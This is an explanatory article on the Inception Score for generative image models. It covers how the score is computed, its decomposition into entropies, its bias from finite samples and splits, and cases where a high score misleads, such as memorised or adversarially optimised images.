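# The Inception Score: how it is computed, and what changes when another classifier replaces the Inception network

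## What is the Inception Score, and why was it invented?

The Inception Score is a number that rates a set of computer-generated images. To compute it, a researcher runs every image through Inception, a neural network already trained to classify objects in photographs, and uses only the network's predictions. The score is high when the prediction for each image is confident and the predictions over the whole set are spread across many classes. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed the score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as an automatic alternative to human raters, and within a year other researchers were ranking their models by it.

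### Generative models and the trouble with judging them

A generative model is a program that produces new data resembling the data it learned from. For example, a model trained on photographs of birds should produce new pictures of birds. Each output is called a sample. The model typically makes samples from random numbers, so it can produce as many as anyone wants.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be real. The two train against each other until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than guess.

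GANs are hard to evaluate because they generate samples but don't assign probabilities to images. Some other generative models do, so a researcher can check whether they give high probabilities to real images from outside the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated these probabilities for GANs by centring a small bell curve on each generated sample and measuring how probable real test images were under all the curves together. They said that the estimate was noisy and performed poorly in high-dimensional spaces, such as the space of images, but they knew of no better method and called for research into evaluation.

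The training loss does not help much either, because it only measures how well a generator does against its own discriminator. A poor generator facing a poor discriminator can have the same loss as a good generator facing a good one. So most people judged generators by looking at their images.

### From an image to a list of probabilities

An image classifier takes an image and divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes, called the label list. The probabilities for an image x are written p(y|x). The network first gives each class a raw number. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and the raw numbers are 2.2 for cat and 0 for dog, softmax gives 9.03/(9.03 + 1), or about 0.9, for cat and 0.1 for dog.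 This classifier has to divide the probability between cat and dog even when the picture shows a teapot.

Entropy measures how evenly such a list of probabilities is spread across the classes. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the classes and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0.325 for the prediction (0.9, 0.1) and zero for (1, 0). It is 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5), which is the maximum for two classes.

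The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities P lies from another list Q over the same classes: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q). Suppose the classifier gives one image (0.9, 0.1), while its average prediction over the whole set is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of the single prediction from the average is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.368. If every image in the set received the same prediction, each would equal the average and the divergence would be zero. (Order matters, by the way. Swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.511.)

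### The network and the three datasets

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by the objects they show. The Inception network learned from a subset of 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The labels come from paid workers who voted on each candidate image. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five errors. The list of classes is unusual in that it includes 120 breeds of dog, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions.

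*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the version of Inception used to compute the score. The network takes a 299×299-pixel colour image and uses a softmax to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet's validation photographs, its most probable class was wrong 21.2% of the time, and its five most probable classes didn't include the right one 5.6% of the time. This was a strong result in 2015. A trained copy was publicly available, and Salimans and colleagues downloaded it.

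CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed the dataset in 2009 for evaluating generative models, although it became better known as a test for classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image is about a ninth as wide as the input Inception expects, and most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have no counterpart among the ten.

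MNIST, described in *THE MNIST DATABASE* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28×28 pixels in grey levels and has a label from 0 to 9. Modern classifiers recognise these digits easily, and the best one listed in *THE MNIST DATABASE* misclassifies only 0.23% of the test images. ImageNet's photographs of animals and objects look very different from handwritten digits, so people who work with MNIST often replace Inception with a digit classifier.

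### What "unlabelled" means

People usually compare a classifier's output with the right answer. CIFAR-10 has a label for each image, so they can count how often a classifier is correct. A generator makes images from random numbers, without labels, and an image may not show anything in particular. This means that accuracy can't be computed for generated images.

The Inception Score uses the classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. If Inception gives an image a probability of 0.97 for one class, this counts as a sign that the image contains a recognisable object, although no person checks whether it does. The calculation also uses no real images, so it does not measure whether the generated set resembles the training data.

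### Why human raters were not enough

Salimans and colleagues mainly wanted to make GANs train more reliably. They had several new techniques and needed to show that these produced better images. They first tested this by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort generated images from real ones on a web page they had built. They took more mistakes by the workers as a sign of a better generator.

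Human ratings depended not only on the generator but also on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. They also changed drastically once the page gave workers feedback on their mistakes, because the workers learned to spot fakes better. Two laboratories with slightly different web pages could therefore reach different verdicts on the same images. Human rating also takes time and money, which is a problem for anyone comparing dozens of training runs.

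The automatic score starts from two expectations. An image with a meaningful object in it should get a prediction with low entropy, since the classifier puts most of its probability on one class. A generator that varies its output should produce an average prediction, p(y), with high entropy, since different images fall into different classes. To combine the two, Salimans and colleagues took the KL divergence of each image's prediction from p(y), averaged it over the images, and raised e to that power. The last step only makes the values easier to compare. They recommended using a large set of images, such as 50,000, because the score partly measures diversity.

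CatGAN, an earlier GAN variant, used a quantity closely related to the Inception Score as a training objective. Salimans and colleagues had less success using it for training and found it more useful for evaluation.

### How they checked it

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed the workers an even mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and images from the team's best model. The workers sorted 78.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, the workers' accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the images with the highest scores were harder to tell from real ones.

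This is some evidence, but not much. Filtering moved the workers' accuracy only about a quarter of the way from 78.7% to chance, and they still recognized even the top-scoring images as generated more often than not. The workers may also have been weak judges. The researchers themselves sorted the same kind of mixture with over 95% accuracy, and they attributed the difference to the workers being unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or unmotivated. They did not report their own accuracy on the filtered images.

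This test also differs from the way people use the score. The score is computed over a whole set of images, so choosing the top 1% requires a value for each image, presumably the KL divergence of that image's prediction from the average prediction. The test shows that images with sharper predictions tend to look more real, but it shows very little about diversity, and it does not show that a model with a higher score is better.

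For comparisons between models there was an ablation study, in which the researchers changed or removed one part of their method at a time and scored 50,000 images from each version. Salimans and colleagues reported these scores for CIFAR-10:

| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 11.24 ± 0.12 |
| Full method | 8.09 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary instead of virtual batch normalisation | 7.54 ± 0.07 |
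| No labels in training, historical averaging added | 6.86 ± 0.06 |
| No label smoothing | 6.83 ± 0.06 |
| No labels in training | 4.36 ± 0.04 |
| No minibatch features | 3.87 ± 0.03 |

Most of these techniques stabilise training. Virtual batch normalisation rescales the generator's internal values using a fixed batch of reference examples. Historical averaging penalises a network's parameters for straying far from their past average, and label smoothing lowers the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to about 0.9. Minibatch features instead let the discriminator compare the images in a batch with one another, so it can easily catch a generator that produces near-copies of one picture.

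As one would hope, real images score highest, and the version without minibatch features, which has the least protection against near-copies, scores lowest. All the models that had even partly collapsed onto a few outputs scored low. The real images' score of 11.24 is a little odd because it is higher than the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Perfectly confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes would give exactly 10. The score can be higher only because Inception spreads the images over its own 1,000 classes.

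The paper uses the table to show both that the training techniques work, since they raise the score, and that the score works, since it ranks the better techniques higher. This reasoning is circular unless something outside the table establishes which images are better. For the ablated models, the researchers relied on their own view of the samples: "in our opinion, the Inception score correlates well with our subjective judgment". They published no worker ratings for the individual rows and no correlation coefficient.

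In the ablation, removing labels from training cut the score from 8.09 to 4.36. This result can't show whether the drop reflects worse-looking images or only images that are harder to classify. Salimans and colleagues also found that training with labels made images look better to human annotators, and they suggested that human vision is tuned to whatever reveals an object's class. If so, the score and human judgment respond to the same thing. But training with labels also pushes a generator to make images that are easy to classify, which would raise the score even if the images looked no better to people.

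"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" recommends using the score as a "rough guide" for evaluating models trained by some independent criterion, and warns that optimising it directly would produce images that only fool the classifier.

The modest claim was appropriate, because the check covered only one dataset, one classifier and the generators of 2016. Those generators were crude by later standards. When the same team trained one on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, it produced fur, eyes and noses that did not form a coherent animal. A measure that separates vaguely recognisable objects from shapeless images may not separate two good models from each other, and the paper did not test whether it does. The paper also did not test the score on digits. Workers told generated MNIST images from real ones in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, which is close to guessing, but the paper reported no Inception Score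 to compare with that figure.

Other researchers soon used the score for more than this. In March 2017, *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* ranked models on CIFAR-10 by Inception Score, with 8.09 for the 2016 method, 8.25 for a model called AC-GAN and 8.59 for one called S-GAN. The same table lists two scores for DCGAN, an older design, 6.58 from one paper and 7.16 for the best variant in another. These two scores differ by 0.58, which is more than the 0.50 between the 2016 method and S-GAN.

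## How is the score calculated from a set of images?

The calculation turns a folder of generated images into a single number. If p(y|x) is the classifier's prediction for image x and p(y) is the average prediction over the whole set, the formula is

Inception Score = exp( average over all images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ).

In practice, a program goes through six steps:

1. Resize every image to 299×299 pixels.
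2. Run each image through the network and keep its 1,000 probabilities, p(y|x).
3. Average these lists class by class to get p(y).
4. Compute the KL divergence of each image's p(y|x) from p(y).
5. Average the divergences over the images.
6. Raise e to the power of that average.

The formula doesn't specify how to resize the images. MMagic, a software library for image generation, uses bicubic interpolation by default, which calculates each new pixel from a four-by-four block of old ones. This enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 1,024 pixels to 89,401, so nearly all the pixels that enter the network are interpolated.

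An image's divergence depends on the rest of the set because p(y) is computed from all the images. If the classifier is certain that an image shows a truck, the image's divergence is ln 10, or 2.30, when trucks make up a tenth of the set, and ln 2, or 0.69, when they make up half.

### A ten-class example

Suppose, for simplicity, that a classifier has ten classes instead of 1,000. It gives every image a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, and each class gets the 0.91 for a tenth of the images. Then p(y) is 0.1 for every class. Each image's divergence is 0.91 × ln(0.91/0.1) + 9 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1), or 1.802. The average is therefore also 1.802, and the score is e^1.802, or 6.06.

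Now suppose the generator makes only five of the ten classes. The average probability of each class it makes is (0.91 + 4 × 0.01)/5 = 0.19, and each missing class has an average of 0.01. The divergence of each image falls to 0.91 × ln(0.91/0.19) + 4 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.19), or 1.308. The missing classes add nothing because each image's probability for them, 0.01, equals the average. The score is 3.70.

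If the generator makes only one class, every divergence is zero and the score is 1.

### Splitting the score into two entropies

The divergence of one image is a sum over classes of p(y|x) × ln(p(y|x)/p(y)). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this sum splits into two parts:

Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) ln p(y).

The first part is the entropy of the image's prediction with a minus sign. Averaged over the images, it becomes −H(y|x), where H(y|x) is the average entropy of the single predictions. In the second part, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so averaging only turns p(y|x) into p(y). That leaves −Σ p(y) ln p(y), which is H(y), the entropy of the average prediction. Therefore

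ln(Inception Score) = H(y) − H(y|x).

H(y) is the diversity term and H(y|x) is the confidence term. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) points out that their difference is the mutual information between the image and its class, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an image is picked at random from the set, and a class is then drawn using the classifier's probabilities for that image. Someone who hasn't seen the image has an uncertainty of H(y) about the class. Knowing which image was picked reduces that uncertainty to H(y|x) on average, and the log of the score is the size of this reduction.

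The score lies between 1 and the number of classes, K, which is 1,000 for Inception. Knowing the image can't increase the uncertainty about the class on average, so H(y) − H(y|x) is at least zero and the score is at least 1. The difference is largest when H(y|x) is zero and H(y) is at its maximum, ln K, which gives a score of K.

The table shows the two terms for the ten-class example, along with two extreme cases.

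| Predictions for single images | Classes the set uses | Diversity term | Confidence term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 on one class, 0.01 on each other | all ten equally | 2.303 | 0.500 | 6.06 |
| 0.91 on one class, 0.01 on each other | five equally | 1.808 | 0.500 | 3.70 |
| 0.91 on one class, 0.01 on each other | one | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.1 on every class | none in particular | 2.303 | 2.303 | 1 |
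| 1 on one class, 0 on each other | all ten equally | 2.303 | 0 | 10 |

If the classifier gives every class equal probability for every image, the score is 1, because the average prediction is no more even than the individual ones. The score is also 1 if the generator makes the same clear image every time. Telling these two failures apart requires looking at the two terms separately, but papers usually report only the score.

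### An effective number of classes

The exponential makes the result easier to read as a number of classes. If the classifier assigns a set's images evenly to m classes with complete confidence, the set's entropy is ln m, and raising e to that power gives m. For an uneven spread, exp(H) gives the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. For example, if half the images fall into one class and the other half are spread evenly over nine more, the set covers ten classes, but its effective number is 6.

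The score is a quotient of two such numbers:

Inception Score = exp(H(y)) / exp(H(y|x)).

The numerator is the effective number of classes across the whole set, and the denominator is the effective number of classes in a typical single prediction. The ratio is 10/1.65, or 6.06, in the first row of the table and 6.10/1.65, or 3.70, in the second. The numerator in the second row is above 5 because every prediction leaves some probability on the five missing classes.

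A score of about 6 can come from a generator that makes somewhat unclear images of all ten classes, or from one that makes perfectly clear images of only six.

Barratt and Sharma found that Inception's predictions for CIFAR-10 training images have an average entropy of 4.664 bits (using base-2 logarithms), which corresponds to an effective number of about 25 of its 1,000 classes. If a set of images has this average entropy and a score of 10, the prediction averaged over the set has an effective number of about 250 classes.

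### Fifty thousand images in ten splits

Researchers usually generate 50,000 images, divide them into ten splits of 5,000, and compute a score for each split using that split's own p(y). They then report the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. Salimans and colleagues reported 11.24 ± 0.12 for real CIFAR-10 images, where 0.12 is the standard deviation across splits. The mean varies less than the score of a single split, with a standard error of about 0.04. Neither the standard deviation nor the standard error accounts for variation from training the same model again or for errors that all ten splits share.

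The order of the images can matter too. A copy of the original code on GitHub, *inception score*, splits the list of predictions into consecutive pieces, while TorchMetrics' *Inception Score*, from a widely used software library, splits it at random. The two should agree closely if the images are shuffled. But if a generator makes ten classes perfectly and saves its images class by class, each consecutive split contains a single class and scores 1, although the whole set would score 10.

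This may have affected a published figure. With one copy of Inception, Barratt and Sharma scored the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet in ten splits and got 63.702 ± 7.869. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, scored BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, fifty times with 5,000 images each and got 92.96 ± 2.135. The real photographs scored much lower than the generated images and varied much more, which is strange. Sorting the photographs by class would explain both differences, since each split would hold only about 100 of the 1,000 classes. Barratt and Sharma don't give the order, so this is a guess.

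### Why too few images lower the score

A score from a small set is too low on average. With only one image, p(y) is the prediction for that image, so the score is 1 however good the generator is. N images can't score above N, because finding out which one someone picked can't reduce uncertainty about the class by more than ln N. The example in the TorchMetrics documentation scores 100 images of random noise in ten splits of ten, so no split could score above 10. The noise scores 1.05, close to the minimum of 1.

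The error comes from H(y). Suppose a generator produces images of ten classes equally often. Ten random images will cover only 6.5 of the classes on average, and even a large set will contain a few more images of some classes than of others. The classes therefore look less evenly distributed than they are, so the estimate of H(y) is too low.

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain the general reason in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the sample proportions into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. The proportions are right on average, but entropy is a concave function (its graph bends downwards). By Jensen's inequality, the average entropy of noisy proportions is therefore lower than the entropy of the average proportions. For example, suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the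 sample shows (0.6, 0.4) half the time and (0.4, 0.6) the other half. The proportions average out correctly, but each sample has an entropy of 0.673, which is below the true value of 0.693.

The confidence term doesn't have this problem. The classifier gives the complete list p(y|x) for each image, so the list doesn't have to be estimated from counts, and the average entropy over a random sample is right on average. The score is therefore too low on average. In other uses of mutual information, the estimate can be too high. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly adjectives depend on the nouns they modify, in which both entropies come from word counts. In Italian, the plug-in estimate of the association was 20.00% of its possible maximum, and the best estimator from their earlier tests reduced it to 11.41%.

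The size of the downward error in H(y) is roughly

(K − 1)/2N,

where K is the number of classes and N is the number of images. Miller and Madow worked out this correction in the 1940s and 1950s. It holds when predictions are nearly certain, so that each image counts as one draw of one class. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. For 1,000 classes and 5,000 images it is 999/10,000, or about 0.1 nats, which lowers the score by almost 10%. With all 50,000 images in one set it is 0.01 nats, or 1%. For ten classes and 5,000 images it is only 0.0009 nats, so a score of 10 comes out as 9.99. Someone who replaces Inception with a ten-class classifier can practically ignore the problem.

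The reliability of the score depends on the number of images per class. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the plug-in estimate becomes reliable only when the samples far outnumber the classes. If the two grow in proportion, the worst-case error does not approach zero, even with the Miller–Madow correction. A split of 5,000 images has an average of five images per ImageNet class, and about seven of the 1,000 classes will be missing by chance even if the generator makes them all equally often.

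### How the number of splits changes the score

More splits mean fewer images in each, so the choice of ten affects the result. *A Note on the Inception Score* gives the scores of 50,000 images, with the same network throughout, for different numbers of splits:

| Splits | Images per split | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.9147 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 9.9091 | 0.00214 |
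| 5 | 10,000 | 9.8927 | 0.1010 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.8669 | 0.1863 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.8144 | 0.2220 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.6653 | 0.3075 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.4523 | 0.3815 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.0884 | 0.4950 |

The score falls at every step. The usual ten splits cost only 0.05 compared with one, which is about half a percent and much less than the 10% that the Miller–Madow formula gives for 1,000 classes. The formula assumes near-certain predictions spread over all the classes, and a score near 10 is very far from that. But 200 splits cost more than 0.8, which is larger than many of the differences between models that people have published as progress. (The standard deviation of zero for one split just means that there was nothing to compare.)

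Barratt and Sharma propose computing p(y) once, from the entire set, and reporting the average divergence without exponentiating it. The average is then the same however the program groups the images. Exponentiating each group's average before combining them would make the result depend on the grouping. For example, if two halves of a set have average divergences of 2.0 and 2.6, the overall average is 2.3, and e^2.3 is 9.97. Exponentiating each half first gives 7.39 and 13.46, with a mean of 10.43.

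Their version directly measures the reduction in uncertainty about the class. The first row of the ten-class example would score 1.80 nats, or 2.60 bits, instead of 6.06. They would base the error bar on the variation between single images instead of between splits.

Computing p(y) only once is hard to object to, but whether to keep the exponential is partly a matter of taste. On a log scale, the scores of 8.09 and 7.54 that Salimans and colleagues reported become 2.09 and 2.02, which look much closer together. Using all 50,000 images for p(y) makes the bias about ten times smaller than using splits of 5,000, but some remains because p(y) is still estimated from a finite set.

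### Why equal sample sizes are not enough

Chong and Forsyth show that the bias depends on the generator as well as on the number of images. Even if everyone uses 5,000 images per split, the scores of different models can be too low by different proportions, so fixing the number of images doesn't make comparisons fair.

They derive it for two classes. Let P be the average probability of the first class over all the images a generator could make, and let C be the variance of that probability from image to image. The log of the score is then too low by approximately

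C / (2N × P(1 − P)).

If every prediction is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the two classes are equally common, P is 0.5 and C is 0.25, so the bias is 1/2N. This agrees with the Miller–Madow formula for K = 2. If the predictions are (0.9, 0.1) for half the images and (0.1, 0.9) for the rest, C is 0.16 and the bias falls to 0.64/2N. If every image gets the same prediction, C and the bias are both zero. So, at a given sample size, the bias lowers the score more for a generator with clear and varied images than for one that has collapsed.

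With many classes, the bias can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Inception assigns each of model A's images to a single class with certainty, and the images are spread evenly over ten of the 1,000 classes. Model A's true score is then 10. For each of model B's images, Inception gives one class a probability of 0.433 and divides the remaining 0.567 evenly among the other 999. Each of the 1,000 classes is the most likely one equally often, so model B's true score is 10.05. In a set of 5,000 images, each of model A's ten classes is the most likely one about 500 times, and each of model B's 1,000 classes about five times. The bias is about 0.0009 nats for model A and 0.019 for model B, so on average model A scores 9.99 and model B scores 9.86.

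Averaging over ten splits of 5,000 wouldn't help, since every split has the same bias. Scoring all 50,000 images as one set would rank the models correctly, with about 10.00 for model A and 10.03 for model B.

Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators by scores from a finite number of images. This seems too strong to me. They prove that the bias differs between models, but their example of a reversal uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images lie from real ones using the network's internal features. They trained two DCGANs with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. They show no such reversal for the Inception Score. In Barratt and Sharma's table, going from 50,000 images to 5,000 changes the score by only 0.05, which could hardly overturn a difference of 0.5 between two similar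 models with scores around 10. There is more reason to worry about models trained on ImageNet, where scores are higher and there are more classes.

### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, apart from smaller terms in 1/N² and beyond. If one plots the score against 1/N, the points should therefore lie close to a straight line, and the height of the line at 1/N = 0 estimates the score for infinitely many images. Chong and Forsyth turn this into a procedure:

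1. Generate 50,000 images and run them all through Inception once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal steps from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the predictions, take that many and compute the score.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of 1/N.
5. Read off the value of the line at 1/N = 0.

Barratt and Sharma's table is a rough illustration, although it contains averages over splits and not single samples. The score is 9.9147 at 1/N = 0.00002 and 9.8669 at 1/N = 0.0002. A line through these two points reaches 9.92 at zero and predicts 9.893 for 10,000 images, which matches the 9.8927 in the table. For 250 images it predicts 8.86, well below the actual 9.09, so the line fits poorly for sets that small. Chong and Forsyth use at least 5,000 images for every point. In their experiments with FID, spacing the points evenly in N also worked better than spacing them evenly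 in 1/N, which would put most of the points among the small and noisy samples.

The predicted score for infinitely many images can't be checked directly, so Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000 and compared the prediction with the actual score. Over 50 runs, the predictions were close for two versions of BigGAN, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models, and going from 50,000 to 100,000 images covers half the distance to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

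Extrapolation removes bias but not noise. The 15 samples all come from the same 50,000 images, so if those images happen to be unusual, the whole line can shift even when it fits the points well. Chong and Forsyth recommend repeating the procedure with new images to see how much the estimate varies.

Chong and Forsyth also reduce the noise by changing the generator's input. A GAN normally makes its images from independent random numbers, which leave gaps in some places and form clusters in others. A Sobol sequence is a list of points that fills the space more evenly. They convert these points to the bell-shaped distribution that the generator expects and use them as its input. For BigGAN on ImageNet, with 5,000 images per score, this reduced the standard deviation over 50 runs from 2.135 to 1.640. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.1223 to 0.1018.

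They also say that Sobol points always give better scores, but the evidence is weak. The ImageNet mean rose from 92.96 to 93.21 with one way of converting the points and fell to 92.89 with another, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Using Sobol points also requires control over the generator's input, so someone who has only a folder of finished images can't use them, but can still fit the line.

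### Choosing a model with few images

Sometimes generating even 50,000 images per model takes too long, for example when each image is large. In *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, Hu, Leung and Farnia (2024) address the case where someone only wants to find the model with the highest score. They compute an upper bound on the true score that holds with high probability, instead of trying to remove the bias.

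The bound starts from the plug-in estimates of the two entropies and adds an allowance for error. For the confidence term, the allowance grows with the variation between images and shrinks as the number of images increases. For the diversity term, the allowance is a shift in each class's average probability towards 1/e (about 0.37), where −p ln p is largest. The size of the shift depends on how much that class's probability varies and on the number of images.

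The IS-UCB algorithm repeatedly takes five new images from whichever model currently has the highest bound. A model with few images has a wide allowance, so the algorithm tries it again even if its first images scored badly. A simpler "greedy" method, which always picks the model with the highest current score, can abandon a good model after an unlucky start.

Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 images across all the models, and averaged the results over 20 trials. On models trained on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ, a dataset of faces, IS-UCB did clearly better than the greedy method and than a version whose allowance ignored the data. In a test with 20 variants of a face generator, the two simpler methods kept generating images from variants with little diversity. These tests defined the best model as the one with the highest ordinary score on 50,000 images, so IS-UCB needs fewer images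 to find the model that score would pick, but its choice is subject to any bias that remains in the score.

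## What can a high score fail to show?

A high score doesn't mean that the generated images resemble real ones, because the formula uses no real images. This is true even if the sample is so large that the bias no longer matters and the classifier has a class for everything in the images.

### When real data scores lower than a bad generator

*A Note on the Inception Score* illustrates this with data that are single numbers instead of images. The numbers come from two equally common classes, which follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1. Both curves have a variance of 2, so they overlap a lot. The best possible classifier for these data gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). This is only 0.73 at x = 1, the centre of that class, but more than 0.9999 at x = 10, a value that real data would practically never contain.

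With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. Barratt and Sharma point out that a generator reaches it by producing only minus infinity and plus infinity, half the time each. They don't give the other scores, but numerical integration does:

| What the generator produces | Score |
|---|---|
| The true distribution | 1.22 |
| A bell curve centred on 0 with variance 20 | 1.53 |
| Any number from −100 to 100, all equally likely | 1.97 |
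| Only minus and plus infinity | 2 |

The perfect generator gets the lowest score because many of the numbers it generates lie where the two classes overlap, and a good classifier should be unsure about those. The other generators put more of their numbers far from the overlap, where the classifier is certain. The classifier is already the best possible, so replacing it wouldn't fix the ranking.

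Photographs can be ambiguous too. Some huskies look like malamutes, and a picture of a desk may show several objects that each have their own ImageNet class. A generator that leaves out such pictures gets more confident predictions than one that produces them as often as they appear in the real data.

### One picture per class

The score uses only the class probabilities that Inception assigns to each image. A program could store one clear picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and output them equally often. If Inception is certain about every picture, the program gets the maximum score of 1,000. It always produces the same goldfish, but its score would be no higher if it produced a thousand different ones. A high score therefore doesn't rule out within-class collapse, in which a generator produces little variety within a class.

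Salimans and colleagues' finding that collapsed models scored low is consistent with this, because a generator that collapses onto a few outputs usually loses whole classes as well, which lowers the diversity term.

Many ImageNet generators are class-conditional, meaning that the user requests a class and the model generates an image of it, so they can't easily leave classes out. If the user requests all classes equally often and the images are recognisable, the diversity term is close to its maximum even if the images within each class vary little. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) therefore states that the score "does not penalize lack of variety in class-conditional models".

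Brock and colleagues found that they could improve individual images from their model, BigGAN, by redrawing every random number in the generator's input that was too far from zero, which they call the truncation trick. The stricter the limit, the closer each image comes to one typical picture of its class. A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, had an Inception Score of 171.4 at 256×256 pixels without truncation, with an FID of 6.9 (lower is better). At the limit that gave the highest Inception Score, it scored 317, but its FID rose to 27. Someone who saw only the two Inception Scores might think the second came from a far better model, but the same network produced both sets of images.

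### Copies of the training set

A generator could also score well by reproducing its training images. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a memorised training set with the output of an imperfect GAN that produced new images. The memorised images scored 11.3 and the GAN scored 6.49.

FID has the same fault, even though it uses real images. Against separate test images, the memorised set had an FID of 5.63 and the GAN 38.6 (lower is better). The GAN did better only on a measure based on a network newly trained to tell generated images from real ones, where it scored 12.9 and the memorised set 14.7.

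Gulrajani and colleagues explain that if m images are enough to estimate a measure accurately, the measure can hardly distinguish a good model from a fixed list of m² images drawn from it. This is because m random picks from the list will probably contain no repeats, so they look just like m new images. For a training set of 50,000 images, m is about 224. In Barratt and Sharma's table of splits, groups of 250 images gave a score within 9% of the score for all 50,000, so the score can't show that a generator can produce only 50,000 different images.

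Copied photographs are clear and varied, so they deserve a high score if the score is only meant to describe a set of images. Rewarding copies is more of a problem when researchers compete for the highest score, because copying then beats any attempt to generate something new. Barratt and Sharma ask researchers to report a separate check for copying alongside the score.

On ImageNet, a generator that copied its training set would have a further advantage, because Inception was trained on the same images. Brock and colleagues found that real training photographs score 377 at 256×256 pixels, while the validation photographs, which Inception was not trained on, score only 234.

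### Images optimised for the score

Images can also be altered to make the classifier more confident. Barratt and Sharma started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise Inception's probability for a chosen class, going through all 1,000 classes in turn. The resulting images scored 986. When they started with the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the altered images scored 900 but looked no more natural than before. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10 or 11.

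Images like these are called adversarial examples. They exploit the fact that a neural network can respond strongly to changes in the pixels that mean nothing to a person. (Digit classifiers can likewise be confident about images that show no digit.)

The experiment proves that images optimised directly for the Inception Score can be meaningless and still score almost perfectly. Salimans and colleagues had warned against this kind of optimisation. An ordinary generator gets no feedback from the Inception network during training, so it has no direct way to learn to exploit the score. The experiment doesn't show that any published model got its score this way.

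Barratt and Sharma answer that researchers also optimise the score indirectly, for example by stopping training when it peaks or by using it to choose settings and network designs. Publishing whichever models score highest has the same effect across the field, although Barratt and Sharma expect this to matter only over a long time. The worry is reasonable, but picking the best of a few dozen training runs optimises the score far less strongly than adjusting every pixel.

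### Poor scores, better training data

If generated images are as good as real ones, they should be just as useful for training a classifier. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested this on ImageNet in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a new classifier on these images, and measured how often its top prediction was right for real validation photographs. They compared BigGAN-deep with two models that are not GANs, VQ-VAE-2 and HAM.

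| Training images | Size in pixels | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256×256 | 331.83 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256×256 | 109.39 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256×256 | 43.44 | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128×128 | 71.31 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128×128 | 17.02 | 46.05 | 54.05% |

At both sizes, the classifier trained on images from the model with the lower Inception Score was more accurate by over ten percentage points. FID also ranked the models wrongly. BigGAN-deep was uneven across classes. The classifier trained on its 256×256 images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least some images in every class.

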